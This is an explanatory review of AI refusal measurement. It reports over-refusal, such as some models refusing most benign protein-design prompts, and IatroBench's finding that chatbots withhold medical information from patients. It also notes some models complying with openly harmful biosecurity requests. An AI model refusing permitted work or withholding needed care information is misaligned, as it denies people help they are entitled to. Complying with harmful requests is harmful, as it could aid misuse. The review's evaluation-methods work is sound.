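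The benchmark contains 47 sets of three prompts, and the prompts in each set ask for the same kind of protein-design work on different proteins. The benign tier uses human proteins with no biosecurity warning. The borderline tier uses proteins from pathogens that require a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The dual-use tier covers toxins and proteins from the most tightly controlled organisms. In one set, the three prompts ask for a molecule that binds to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin, respectively. Even the toxin request could have a medical purpose, since a molecule that binds to a toxin might help neutralize it.

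A separate control set has 15 openly harmful prompts, which ask how to optimize a harmful property and mention no defensive or medical purpose. The table shows the percentage refusal rates of eight of the models, counting both direct refusals and answers that deflected the request.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All three tiers | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
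| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 46.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 7.8 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The openly harmful prompts most closely resemble an ordinary refusal test. Seven of the 19 models refused them every time, but DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused only once in 75 attempts. The system prompt may account for part of this gap, because it told every model to answer "as completely as possible". When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on a smaller set of questions, refusal rates moved by 27 to 87 points for three non-Anthropic models and by at most 6.7 points for two Anthropic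 models.

Over-refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompts. Opus 4.6 refused 0.68% of the ordinary harmless prompts in Anthropic's test but a third of the prompts in this benign tier.

#### Does the refusal rate rank models correctly?

Weidener and colleagues argue that a good model should refuse dangerous requests and answer safe ones, so they subtract each model's benign refusal rate from its dual-use refusal rate. The result, called Youden's J, is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. Kimi K2.6 refuses most often, but its J is only 0.04 because it refuses nearly everything. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate and has the highest J, 0.79. Opus 4.7 refuses more than Opus 4.6 but has a lower J, 0.23 compared with 0.67. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so most of Opus 4.7's extra refusals were of benign prompts.

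This ranking depends on the assumption that models should refuse the dual-use prompts, which is debatable when the prompts describe legitimate research. Using the openly harmful prompts instead raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.13 to 0.92. Weidener and colleagues report both versions and treat them as measures of different abilities. Kimi K2.6 scores below 0.1 on both, so the plain refusal rate is still a poor way to rank models by safety, even if they shouldn't have to refuse the dual-use prompts.

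#### Where the refusals come from

The four Anthropic models produced more than half of all refusals. They refused 44% of benign prompts, 93% of borderline prompts and every dual-use prompt, while the other models averaged 13%, 17% and 25%. After adjusting for task type and tier, Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for an Anthropic model. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 6 to 78) because it rests on only 18 models.

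The judges attributed 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals to a safety policy, and all of its refusals on the openly harmful prompts were blocks by a content filter. The researchers therefore interpret the difference in refusal rates as a property of Anthropic's whole service, which may include filters outside the model, so these rates are not evidence about pretraining.

#### Partial answers

A yes-or-no score also misses partial answers, which help with a task but add caveats or leave out steps. On dual-use prompts, DeepSeek R1 never refused and Amazon Nova Pro refused only 1.3% of the time. But DeepSeek R1 gave partial answers to 36.2% of these prompts, and Nova Pro to only 2.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64.3%.

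Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially answered at least a tenth of them. The judges linked only about a third of these models' partial answers to safety policy, misuse or biosecurity. Partial help isn't always a sign of caution, since a model may also leave something out for an unrelated reason, such as lacking the information.

### Why released models cluster

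Developers train their assistants to refuse harmful requests and test each version before release. If a version does badly, they can change the training and test again. Anthropic compares a new model with earlier ones on single-turn tests and corrects clear regressions during training. Early in the training of Opus 4.6, for example, it noticed that the model was refusing too many harmless prompts, traced the problem to prompts with images, and reduced it in later training.

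The published score therefore comes from a model that has already been through this process. Suppose a change in the pretraining data made a model less likely to refuse. The developer might notice the lower score and add safety training until the score recovered. The released model would then refuse as often as its predecessor, even though the pretraining change had an effect. The amount of safety training each model needed would be a better guide to the effect of pretraining than the published score, but developers rarely report it.

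This process makes models behave more alike only if their developers want similar behavior and test for it. Most developers apparently want their assistants to refuse the blunt requests in SimpleSafetyTests. They agree much less about biology research. The 1.3% refusal rates on openly harmful prompts suggest that some developers either don't aim for refusal there or don't enforce it when a system prompt calls for complete answers.

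Small research models often haven't been through such a process. A team studying pretraining usually applies one fixed recipe and reports whatever refusal rate results. For two of the small models that Lu and colleagues trained, for example, the refusal rate fell so far during DPO that neither can have finished above 76%. But a small model trained with a strong safety recipe can still reach the ceiling. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 scores about 99% on the company's ordinary test, and several small open models average above 90% on HELM Safety.

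## How does a score near the ceiling hide a real difference?

If an assistant's refusal rate is already close to 100%, a change in pretraining data can make the assistant considerably more inclined to refuse while hardly raising that rate. Detecting such a small increase takes far more prompts than many refusal benchmarks contain. Correlating scores across models is also harder near the ceiling, because sampling noise can be larger than the real differences between the models, and developers may have released only models that refuse at similar rates.

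### The same shift at 50% and at 99%

The odds of refusal are the chance that a model refuses divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A refusal rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 99% has log-odds of about 4.6. Because log-odds have no upper limit, they can keep rising after the refusal rate has almost leveled off.

Suppose a pretraining intervention raises the log-odds of refusal by 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. If the refusal rate is $p$ without the intervention, the rate with it is

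$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-0.5}}$$

A rate of 50% rises to 62.2%, but a rate of 99% rises only to 99.39%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts that a comparison needs. When each model answers its own random set of prompts once, the formula becomes

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p(1-p) + p'(1-p')}{(p' - p)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts per model. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

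| Refusal rate without the intervention | Refusal rate with it | Difference in points | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | about 250 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 | about 860 |
| 99% | 99.39% | 0.39 | about 8,200 |
| 99.9% | 99.94% | 0.04 | about 81,500 |

The noise also shrinks near the ceiling, because almost all the answers are the same, but the difference shrinks more. Between the first and third rows, the difference becomes 31 times smaller and the noise only 5.5 times smaller. The smaller noise can make a saturated test look unusually precise. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. That is true for scores around 50%. Around 99%, a 2-point gap on 3,000 prompts would be almost eight times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error), but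 two models that both score about 99% can't differ by that much.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the model without the intervention refuses 99% of them, it would fail to refuse about five, and the model with the intervention would fail to refuse about three. The chance that this difference would be statistically significant is at most about one in ten. Even an intervention that eliminated every failure would probably go undetected. An exact test needs at least six failures against none to find a significant difference, and a model with a true failure rate of 1% produces six or more only about 42% of the time.

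Mistakes by the judge further increase the number of prompts needed. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of both models' refusals as something else, the measured rates are about 98.0% and 98.4%. The gap is almost unchanged, but the variance more than doubles, so the comparison needs about 18,500 prompts per model. A 1% error rate is optimistic, since even good judges have disagreed with human readers on roughly 4 to 10% of replies.

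The example also assumes that the intervention shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the model's initial refusal rate. A real intervention might have less effect on a model that already refuses almost everything, which would make the difference even harder to detect.

### Giving both models the same prompts

A researcher can reduce the noise by giving both models the same prompts and comparing their answers prompt by prompt. The variance of the difference between models $A$ and $B$ on a prompt is

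$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The covariance is positive if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, and the larger it is, the fewer prompts the comparison needs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to $p(1-p)$, about half the unpaired value. If this held for refusal, the comparison at 99% would need about 4,100 prompts instead of 8,200. But all of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the result may not apply to refusal.

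The difference is easiest to detect when one model refuses everything the other refuses, plus another 0.39% of the prompts. Whenever the two disagree, it is then always the same model that refuses, and about 2,000 prompts are enough to detect the difference, roughly four times as many as AdvBench has.

Asking each prompt several times may also help. If a model has a 99% chance of refusing every prompt, all the noise comes from chance in its answers, and 16 answers to each AdvBench prompt are about as good as 8,200 separate prompts. If it always refuses 99% of the prompts and never refuses the rest, asking again adds no information. Real models fall between these two cases. Wang used a coding benchmark to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The noise from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the noise from the answers, so averaging over several answers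 greatly improved the comparison.

Miller advises against reducing this noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next token. This can hide the effect under study when scores are near the ceiling. If an intervention raises the chance of refusing a prompt from 80% to 95%, the models with and without the intervention will usually both appear to refuse it every time at temperature zero.

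Rewording or translating existing prompts is an easy way to reach several thousand, but the new prompts add less information than independent ones would. For a mathematics benchmark that asks the same 250 questions in ten languages, Miller found that accounting for the overlap almost doubled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling each question together with all its variants. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so many published comparisons are probably less certain than they look.

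### Noise in a correlation across models

When a study correlates a base-model measure with refusal rates, noise in the rates weakens the correlation. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between models:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

If $\rho_m$ is the reliability of the base-model measure and $\rho_y$ that of the refusal rates, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

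$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_m \, \rho_y}$$

Suppose the true refusal rates of a group of assistants have a standard deviation of 0.3 points around 99%, and each assistant answers 500 prompts. Sampling noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.445 points, which is larger than the real spread. The reliability is

$$\rho_y = \frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.445^2} \approx 0.31$$

A true correlation of 0.6 appears as about 0.34, even if the base-model measure has no noise. If that measure has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation falls to 0.30.

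The same 500 prompts would be enough if the models varied more. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 10 points around 70%, the reliability would be about 0.96 and the observed correlation would be 0.59.

These formulas assume that the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. A judge that makes more mistakes on some models than on others would break this assumption. Differences in post-training recipes already limit the correlation, and the errors lower it further.

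### Selection of similar models

A correlation can also be weak because the study includes only models that developers chose to release. Suppose a developer trains many candidates and rejects those whose refusal rates are too low or too high. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of refusal rates among the released models, divided by the standard deviation among all the candidates. If the correlation among all candidates is $r$, the correlation among the released ones is

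$$r_{\text{selected}} = \frac{r u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 u^2}}$$

If released models keep a fifth of the original spread in refusal rates, $u$ is 0.2, and a correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.15. Refusal rates hardly vary among these models, although the base-model measure still varies a good deal.

This formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line, that the scatter is the same at every refusal rate, and that developers select models on refusal rate alone. The last assumption is doubtful, because developers also choose models for their usefulness and often give a weak model more safety training instead of discarding it. The formula doesn't cover this extra training, because the model stays in the sample with a new refusal rate.

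Selection and compression at the ceiling both leave a narrow range of scores, but they do so differently. Compression keeps every model in the sample and squeezes their rates together without changing their order. Converting the exact rates to log-odds would recover the original spread, so more prompts help by making the estimated rates more precise. After selection, the remaining models really are alike, and more prompts can't bring back the ones that developers rejected. To recover that variation, a researcher would have to include models that nobody had selected for their refusal rates, such as research models trained with one fixed recipe.

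Both problems can affect the same study. If selection reduces the correlation from 0.6 to 0.15, and noise then reduces it by the same proportion as in the example with 500 prompts, the observed correlation would be only about 0.08 on average. Detecting a correlation that small with 80% probability would take more than 1,100 models.

### Why more prompts can't replace more models

In a correlation, each model contributes only one point, however many prompts it answers. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. With ten models the threshold is 0.63, and with twenty it is 0.44.

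The next table gives the approximate chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 when refusal rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points around 99%. It assumes that the base-model measure has no noise and that there is no selection.

| Models | 500 prompts each | 5,000 prompts each | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9% | 18% | 22% |
| 20 | 30% | 71% | 82% |
| 68 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

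With six models, the study has less than a one-in-four chance of success, even with unlimited prompts. Increasing the number of models to 68 while keeping 500 prompts raises the chance to 80%. Adding prompts is still worthwhile once a study has about twenty models, and it usually costs far less than adding pretraining runs.

More prompts can't replace repeated training runs in a controlled comparison. Wang compared models trained with different random seeds and found significant differences on one question-answering benchmark more often than sampling noise alone would predict.

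*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether chatbots withhold from patients medical information that they give to doctors. It collected plenty of answers, but from very few models. In one case, a patient with ten days of pills left asks how to taper off alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. In the matching case, a psychiatrist asks about a patient in the same position. An AI judge graded each answer for harmful omissions, and the gap between the grades for answers to patients and to doctors measured how much more a model withheld from patients.

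Before collecting the main data, Gringras registered a prediction that the gap would be larger in models with more safety training, and ranked the models from Llama 4 Maverick (least) to Claude Opus 4.6 (most). Six models gave 3,600 answers in the main run, but many of GPT-5.2's were blank, so the test compared only the other five. The rank correlation was 0.10 (one-sided p = 0.475). Gringras calculated that the correlation would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant.

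A second test checked whether the correlation was close enough to zero to ignore, meaning between −0.30 and 0.30. It failed too, because the 90% confidence interval ran from −0.79 to 0.85. The results didn't support the prediction, but they also didn't rule out a strong relationship in either direction.

With only five models, one can also change the result completely. Opus had the largest gap, 0.65, when it graded the answers itself, but its gap was only 0.06 when Gemini 3 Flash graded them. If Opus's gap had been the smallest and the other four models had kept their order, the correlation would have been −0.90. The prediction was about safety training rather than pretraining, but a base-model measure tested on five assistants would have the same problem.

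### A safety method with and without room to improve

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested the same safety method on models that often answered harmfully and on models that already refused almost everything. The results show how much smaller a measured difference can become near the ceiling. They don't show whether differences from pretraining survive post-training, because the method is a form of DPO, which is itself a post-training method.

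Ordinary DPO presents its pairs of answers in random order. The curriculum divides training into three stages, starting with pairs whose safe answer is closer to what the model already writes and gradually adding harder ones. After each stage, the latest model replaces the reference copy, which ordinary DPO keeps frozen. The main experiments used versions of three open models from which other people had removed the safety guardrails. Kumar and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the original models, which still had their developers' safety training.

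The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on SorryBench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. The last column gives the difference between the two methods in log-odds.

| Model | Guardrails at the start | Ordinary DPO | Curriculum | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | removed | 35.2 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | intact | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | removed | 28.9 | 20.6 | 8.3 | 0.45 |
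| LLaMA-3-8B | intact | 6.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.60 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | removed | 17.8 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 1.12 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | intact | 5.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.45 |

On AdvBench, the difference for Qwen shrank even more. The curriculum reduced harmful responses from 45.9% to 9.7% in the version without guardrails, but only from 0.2% (one of 520 responses) to zero in the original. Kumar and colleagues attribute the small changes in the original models to their having little room to improve.

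Limited headroom can account for the LLaMA results, where the fall in percentage points was much smaller with guardrails intact but the fall in log-odds was slightly larger. It can't account for all of the Qwen results. If the curriculum had lowered Qwen's log-odds by 0.88 both with and without guardrails, the original model's rate would have fallen from 5.3% to about 2.3%, but it fell only to 4.9%. The developers' safety training may have left Qwen with less to learn from the curriculum.

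Chance could also explain part of the shortfall, because the results for the original models come from one training run each. In the main experiment, Qwen's rate on SorryBench had a standard deviation across runs of 6.1 points for ordinary DPO and 3.6 points for the curriculum. A researcher who saw only the 0.4-point difference in the original Qwen could easily conclude that the curriculum does nothing, even though it roughly halved harmful responses in the other version.

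### Can token probabilities recover the difference?

Token probabilities can differ even when the answers are the same, as in Nguyen's study. A researcher could therefore measure the probability of a refusal instead of counting refusals.

Miller recommends a version of this for tests in which the model's first token is its answer, such as multiple-choice questions. Using the probability of the correct token eliminates the noise from sampling answers. For refusal near the ceiling, converting the probabilities to log-odds would also help, because the shift of 0.5 is then as large at 99% as at 50%. If the shift varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2, about 130 prompts would be enough to detect it, compared with 8,200 when counting refusals.

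The method is harder to apply to refusal than to multiple choice, because a refusal is a whole reply. The researcher has to measure a substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins with "I can't". As with a phrase list, a change in wording can then look like a change in whether the model refuses. Miller also limits the method to tests without chain-of-thought reasoning. A model that reasons before answering may reach a different decision each time, so the researcher has to sample its reasoning repeatedly.

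Kumar and colleagues measured how often each model gave a safe answer a higher probability than an unsafe one, using pairs held out from training. In the original Qwen, this share was 89.9% after ordinary DPO and 91.2% after the curriculum. Both figures left room for improvement, whereas the harmful response rate left almost none. But with about 2,200 pairs and one training run for each method, the 1.3-point gain could be due to chance.

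The main experiment gives a stronger reason for caution, because two models with almost equal scores behaved very differently. Curri-DPO, an earlier curriculum method, scored 89.2% on the same measure with the Qwen model that had no guardrails, and the new curriculum scored 88.8%. But the Curri-DPO model answered 36.4% of AdvBench requests harmfully, compared with 9.7% for the new curriculum's model.

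The size of the probability gap between safe and unsafe answers was more informative than the share of pairs ranked correctly. On average, the gap was about 2.5 times as large after the new curriculum as after ordinary DPO. But DPO trains a model to widen this kind of gap, so a larger gap may partly reflect how far the training went. A researcher would still have to check that it predicts behavior.

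Answer probabilities can reveal differences between models whose scores are bunched near the ceiling. They are most useful in a controlled comparison of open models that answer without reasoning first. They can't increase the number of models in a correlation or bring back the ones that developers rejected.

### Do finer harmfulness scores help?

A judge can also grade how harmful each answer is, instead of only marking whether it is a refusal. This helps when many answers are partly harmful, but much less when 99% are plain refusals. About 515 of the 520 AdvBench answers would then get the same lowest grade, and the average would still depend on the other five or so.

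A graded scale can also have a ceiling, as in *IatroBench*. Gringras had two models grade omissions in the same 767 answers from 0 (best) to 4. Opus checked each answer against a list of six to eight important actions and gave an average grade of 1.06. Gemini 3 Flash followed a simpler rubric and gave an average of 0.15. Gemini gave a perfect grade to 87% of the 551 answers in which Opus found a harmful omission.

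The simpler rubric probably caused much of this. Any answer that gave the user one workable next step could get no grade worse than 1, so a refusal that sent a patient to an emergency department could count as nearly perfect. Two physicians who used the same rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so a more careful human grader would not have solved the problem without a different rubric.

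## Have ordinary harmfulness tests ever detected a change in pretraining data?

Ordinary harmfulness tests have detected changes in pretraining data, but so far only in small models. Two teams changed the pretraining data of models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, gave all versions the same post-training, and found differences in how often the finished models answered harmful requests or in how toxic their writing was. These results are the best evidence against the argument that default behavior is a weak test of pretraining. The best-known number in this research, a fall in harmful responses from 38.8% to 8.4%, comes from assistants that had gone through further training, so it is not part of that evidence.

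### Early results without an assistant

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. A classifier scored every sentence of the training text for toxicity. The method that worked best was conditional training, in which the researchers put one marker before acceptable sentences and another before toxic ones. When they had the model write text beginning with the acceptable marker, its average toxicity score over 4,096 samples was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining.

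The researchers also took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and introduced the feedback at that point. Starting earlier always gave better scores. On a test of whether models reveal personal information, for example, the score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout and 0.0018 with feedback only in the second half (lower is better).

So plain samples of a model's writing can reveal a change in pretraining, and in this case the difference was a factor of almost 13. But Korbak and colleagues never turned their models into chat assistants, and even their shortest period of late feedback took up about a tenth of the training budget, far more than post-training normally does. Their results can't show whether the difference would have remained after training designed to produce refusals.

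### Where the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% comes from

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did train assistants. They also created the rewritten web pages, refusal dialogues and harmfulness marker that Sam and colleagues later used. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with both a language model and a smaller classifier, and kept the higher score. They left text that scored 0 unchanged and used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite text that scored 1 to 3. For instance, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

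The researchers turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into the refusal dialogues. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. They also rewrote these dialogues as moral education articles in the style of ordinary educational web pages.

The model learns to associate the marker with harmful text, which allows a method of generating text called SafeBeam. The model considers several continuations at once, and SafeBeam discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker.

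All the models then went through SFT on a general chat dataset and two safety datasets, with refusals making up about 10% of the examples. Maini and colleagues included the safety data so that the model with standard pretraining would be a strong baseline. They measured harmful responses before SFT, after it, and again after benign fine-tuning on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. The table gives the rates in percent.

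| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44 | 11 |
| After SFT with safety data | near 0 | near 0 |
| After further training on math | 38.8 | 8.4 |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the other two. Base models had to continue a harmful text from its beginning, while the assistants responded to requests from HarmBench, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a set from the Trojan Detection Challenge.

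The headline fall is in the last row. The models had similar results on the ordinary refusal test, shown in the middle row. A researcher who had run only that test would have concluded that changing the pretraining data had achieved nothing, although the same models differed by more than 30 points both before SFT and after the math training. The null result on the refusal test is therefore weak evidence about whether pretraining mattered.

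#### How much of the fall is due to the data?

The 8.4% also depends on more than the pretraining text. Maini and colleagues tested the data changes one after another, without the marker, and measured harmful responses after the math training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
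| Plus moral education | 20.0 |

Changes to the text therefore account for 18.8 points of the fall. The other 11.6 points came with the marker, and probably with SafeBeam, which the marker was designed for. The marker also appeared in some of the SFT examples for the models that used it, so their post-training differed slightly from the standard model's, and the comparison in this second table is cleaner.

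Its most surprising result is the rise to 43.8% when the researchers kept only the safest text. They suggest that a model with no exposure to unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. But the rise is only 5 points, and repeated runs of the same training can differ by that much, as Kumar and colleagues' runs on Qwen did. Chance is less likely to explain the whole fall from 38.8% to 20.0%.

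#### A test by another team

Maini and colleagues released their model as SafeLM. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared it with two models of the same size that they trained themselves. One had standard pretraining. For the other, they split the pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words and added a short verdict after each on whether it was safe. Its SFT examples included the same kind of verdict.

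All three models had harmful response rates near zero on direct requests. The comparison was uncontrolled, since SafeLM had trained on 600 billion tokens, according to its model card, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, and the other two on 100 billion, and the SFT data also differed. But these extra differences make the result more informative, because direct requests failed to distinguish models that differed in almost every part of their training. The models did behave differently under attacks and after further training.

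Li, Tang and colleagues treat direct requests as the easiest of three levels of testing and report that models with standard post-training refuse them reliably. Their main comparisons use the harder levels.

### A difference that was visible after SFT

Sam and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of Maini and colleagues, did find a difference between finished assistants on ordinary harmful requests. They used the same rewritten text, refusal dialogues and marker, and varied when these entered pretraining. Each model trained only on safe text until the researchers added the changed data, after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of the 600 billion tokens. The 0% model therefore had the changed data from the start, and the 100% model never saw it.

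All the models received the same SFT, which included the two safety datasets Maini and colleagues used. The researchers tested each model on the same four sets of harmful requests, first with standard sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely, and again with SafeBeam. The table shows which starting points gave the lowest harmful response rates.

| Stage | Standard sampling | SafeBeam |
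|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After SFT with safety data | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on math | about 20% | 0% |

The second row is the evidence against the argument. With standard sampling, the assistants first trained on the changed data partway through pretraining answered fewer harmful requests than the one trained only on safe text. All of them had the same post-training, which included refusals, but the difference remained.

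This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero rates that Maini and colleagues found at the same stage, on the same four sets of requests and after similar SFT. Sam and colleagues plot the rates and discuss their order, but they don't discuss the size of the gaps after SFT. They may have detected small differences between near-zero rates, or some detail of the test, such as averaging over five sampled answers per request, may have made it more sensitive. Sam and colleagues describe the gaps after the math training as the clearest.

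#### Does the order of the models hold?

Models given the changed data partway through did better than models never given it, whether the researchers tested the base model, the assistant, or the assistant after math training. In this study, a developer relying on either the base-model test or the ordinary refusal test would have had reason to use the data.

The finer ranking is less stable. Starting at 60% was among the best choices for the base model and the assistant, but after the math training, starting at 20% did best and starting at 0% also did well. A developer who chose between 20% and 60% by the assistant's refusal rate could easily have picked the version that did worse after the math training. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best throughout, so the choice of data also depends on how the finished model generates its answers.

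On harmless requests with standard sampling, the models given the changed data early in pretraining (at 0% or 20%) complied slightly more often than the others, so the safer assistants were not simply refusing everything.

#### Could the difference be chance?

The researchers give error bands based on five random seeds, but these seem to cover repeated sampling from the same model rather than repeated pretraining. One pretraining run used 32 H100 processors for six to seven days, or about 5,000 processor-hours. Without a second run of each version, nobody can tell how much two models trained on the same data from the same starting point would differ. This uncertainty matters most for the comparison of 20% with 60%. The advantage over the safe-only model is more believable because the same contrast appeared at all three stages, although a lucky pretraining run could affect all of them.

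Timing and quantity also vary together, because a model that starts earlier sees more rewritten text and more refusal dialogues. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with quantity, which suggests that timing matters independently. With a single run per version, the uneven pattern could also be noise. But the distinction between timing and quantity matters little for whether an ordinary test can detect a change in pretraining data, since both are features of the data.

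### When more toxic data gave a less toxic model

A second team, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), found an even larger difference in finished models, and in the opposite direction from the one the base models suggested. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, they pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus a varying amount of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice with different seeds, and the largest run used 25.7 billion tokens.

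The models continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to draw out toxic continuations. An automatic rater scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The table compares the model trained on filtered text with the one trained on 10% 4chan text.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, filtered | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, filtered | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
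|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic text | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |

The base model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the filtered one, but it became the less toxic of the two after each of the four treatments. Choosing the less toxic base model would therefore have meant choosing the one that ended up more toxic. DPO lowered the filtered model's ToxiGen score by only 2.5 points from its base level, but lowered the other model's by 22 points.

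The researchers suggest this happens because a model needs to represent toxicity clearly before training can suppress it. When a network has more concepts than dimensions, concepts have to share directions in the activations. In their toy model, a rare pattern overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the pattern became more common in the training data. If toxicity is rare in pretraining, pushing the model away from it also disturbs the concepts that overlap with it.

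Two results support this account. Simple classifiers applied to the 4chan model's activations were more accurate at recognizing toxic text, by about one percentage point on average. Steering, which shifts the activations away from toxicity while the model generates text, also worked much better on that model. The benefit had a limit, since ToxiGen scores after DPO were lowest at 15% 4chan text (26.88) and rose again at 20% (29.34).

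Base-model measures can still be useful. Toxic output was the wrong thing to measure, but the base models got steadily better at recognizing toxic text as the 4chan share grew. A test of recognition would have ranked the filtered model and the 10% model correctly.

#### Why the difference stayed visible

Both models still scored far above zero on the harmfulness test after post-training. The SFT data consisted of general instructions, mathematics and code, the DPO data rewarded generally good answers, and neither was mainly meant to improve safety. In contrast, Meta's post-training of Llama 2 left almost no toxicity on ToxiGen, so a difference like this one could hardly have shown up there.

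The SFT rows are weaker evidence than the DPO rows, because gaps of 1.7 and 2.2 points could arise by chance with two runs per version, while gaps of 11.4 and 16.7 points are much less likely to. The study also measured toxic language in continuations, not answers to harmful requests. These can differ, since an assistant can explain how to build a weapon in polite language or refuse in rude language. The results show that differences in pretraining can persist through ordinary post-training and appear in an ordinary test, but they don't show that a refusal rate would have detected this difference.

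### Do these results apply to larger assistants?

All the models in these comparisons are tiny by current standards, which could distort their scores. *TamperBench* (2026) found that small models can look resistant to harmful training only because they cannot give a useful harmful answer. This matters less in a controlled comparison if the models are equally capable, as these roughly were. In Maini and colleagues' tests of general ability, the standard model averaged 42.8% and the one with all the changes to the text averaged 42.9%. In Sam and colleagues' tests, the four versions averaged between 35.6% and 37.2%.

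Model size is therefore more a reason to doubt that the results extend to larger models than to doubt the results themselves. Li, Tang and colleagues found that the benefit of their method persisted up to 4 billion parameters, but they measured it under attack, so their result doesn't show whether plain requests can reveal differences between large models.

The light post-training is a more serious limit. Maini and colleagues and Sam and colleagues used only SFT, and Sam and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data. Commercial developers add preference training and reinforcement learning. More post-training doesn't always narrow the gap between models with different pretraining. In Li, Chen and colleagues' study, the gap on ToxiGen was 1.7 points after SFT and 11.4 after DPO. The gap depends on how close post-training brings the models to the best possible score, and a modest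 amount of safety data was enough to bring them close in Maini and colleagues' experiment.

#### Refusal dialogues in pretraining

In both studies of harmful requests, the pretraining intervention includes refusal dialogues like those developers normally use in SFT. A model pretrained on many of them has in effect started its safety training early. If it later refuses more often, the test may have detected the extra refusal training rather than a broader change in the model's character.

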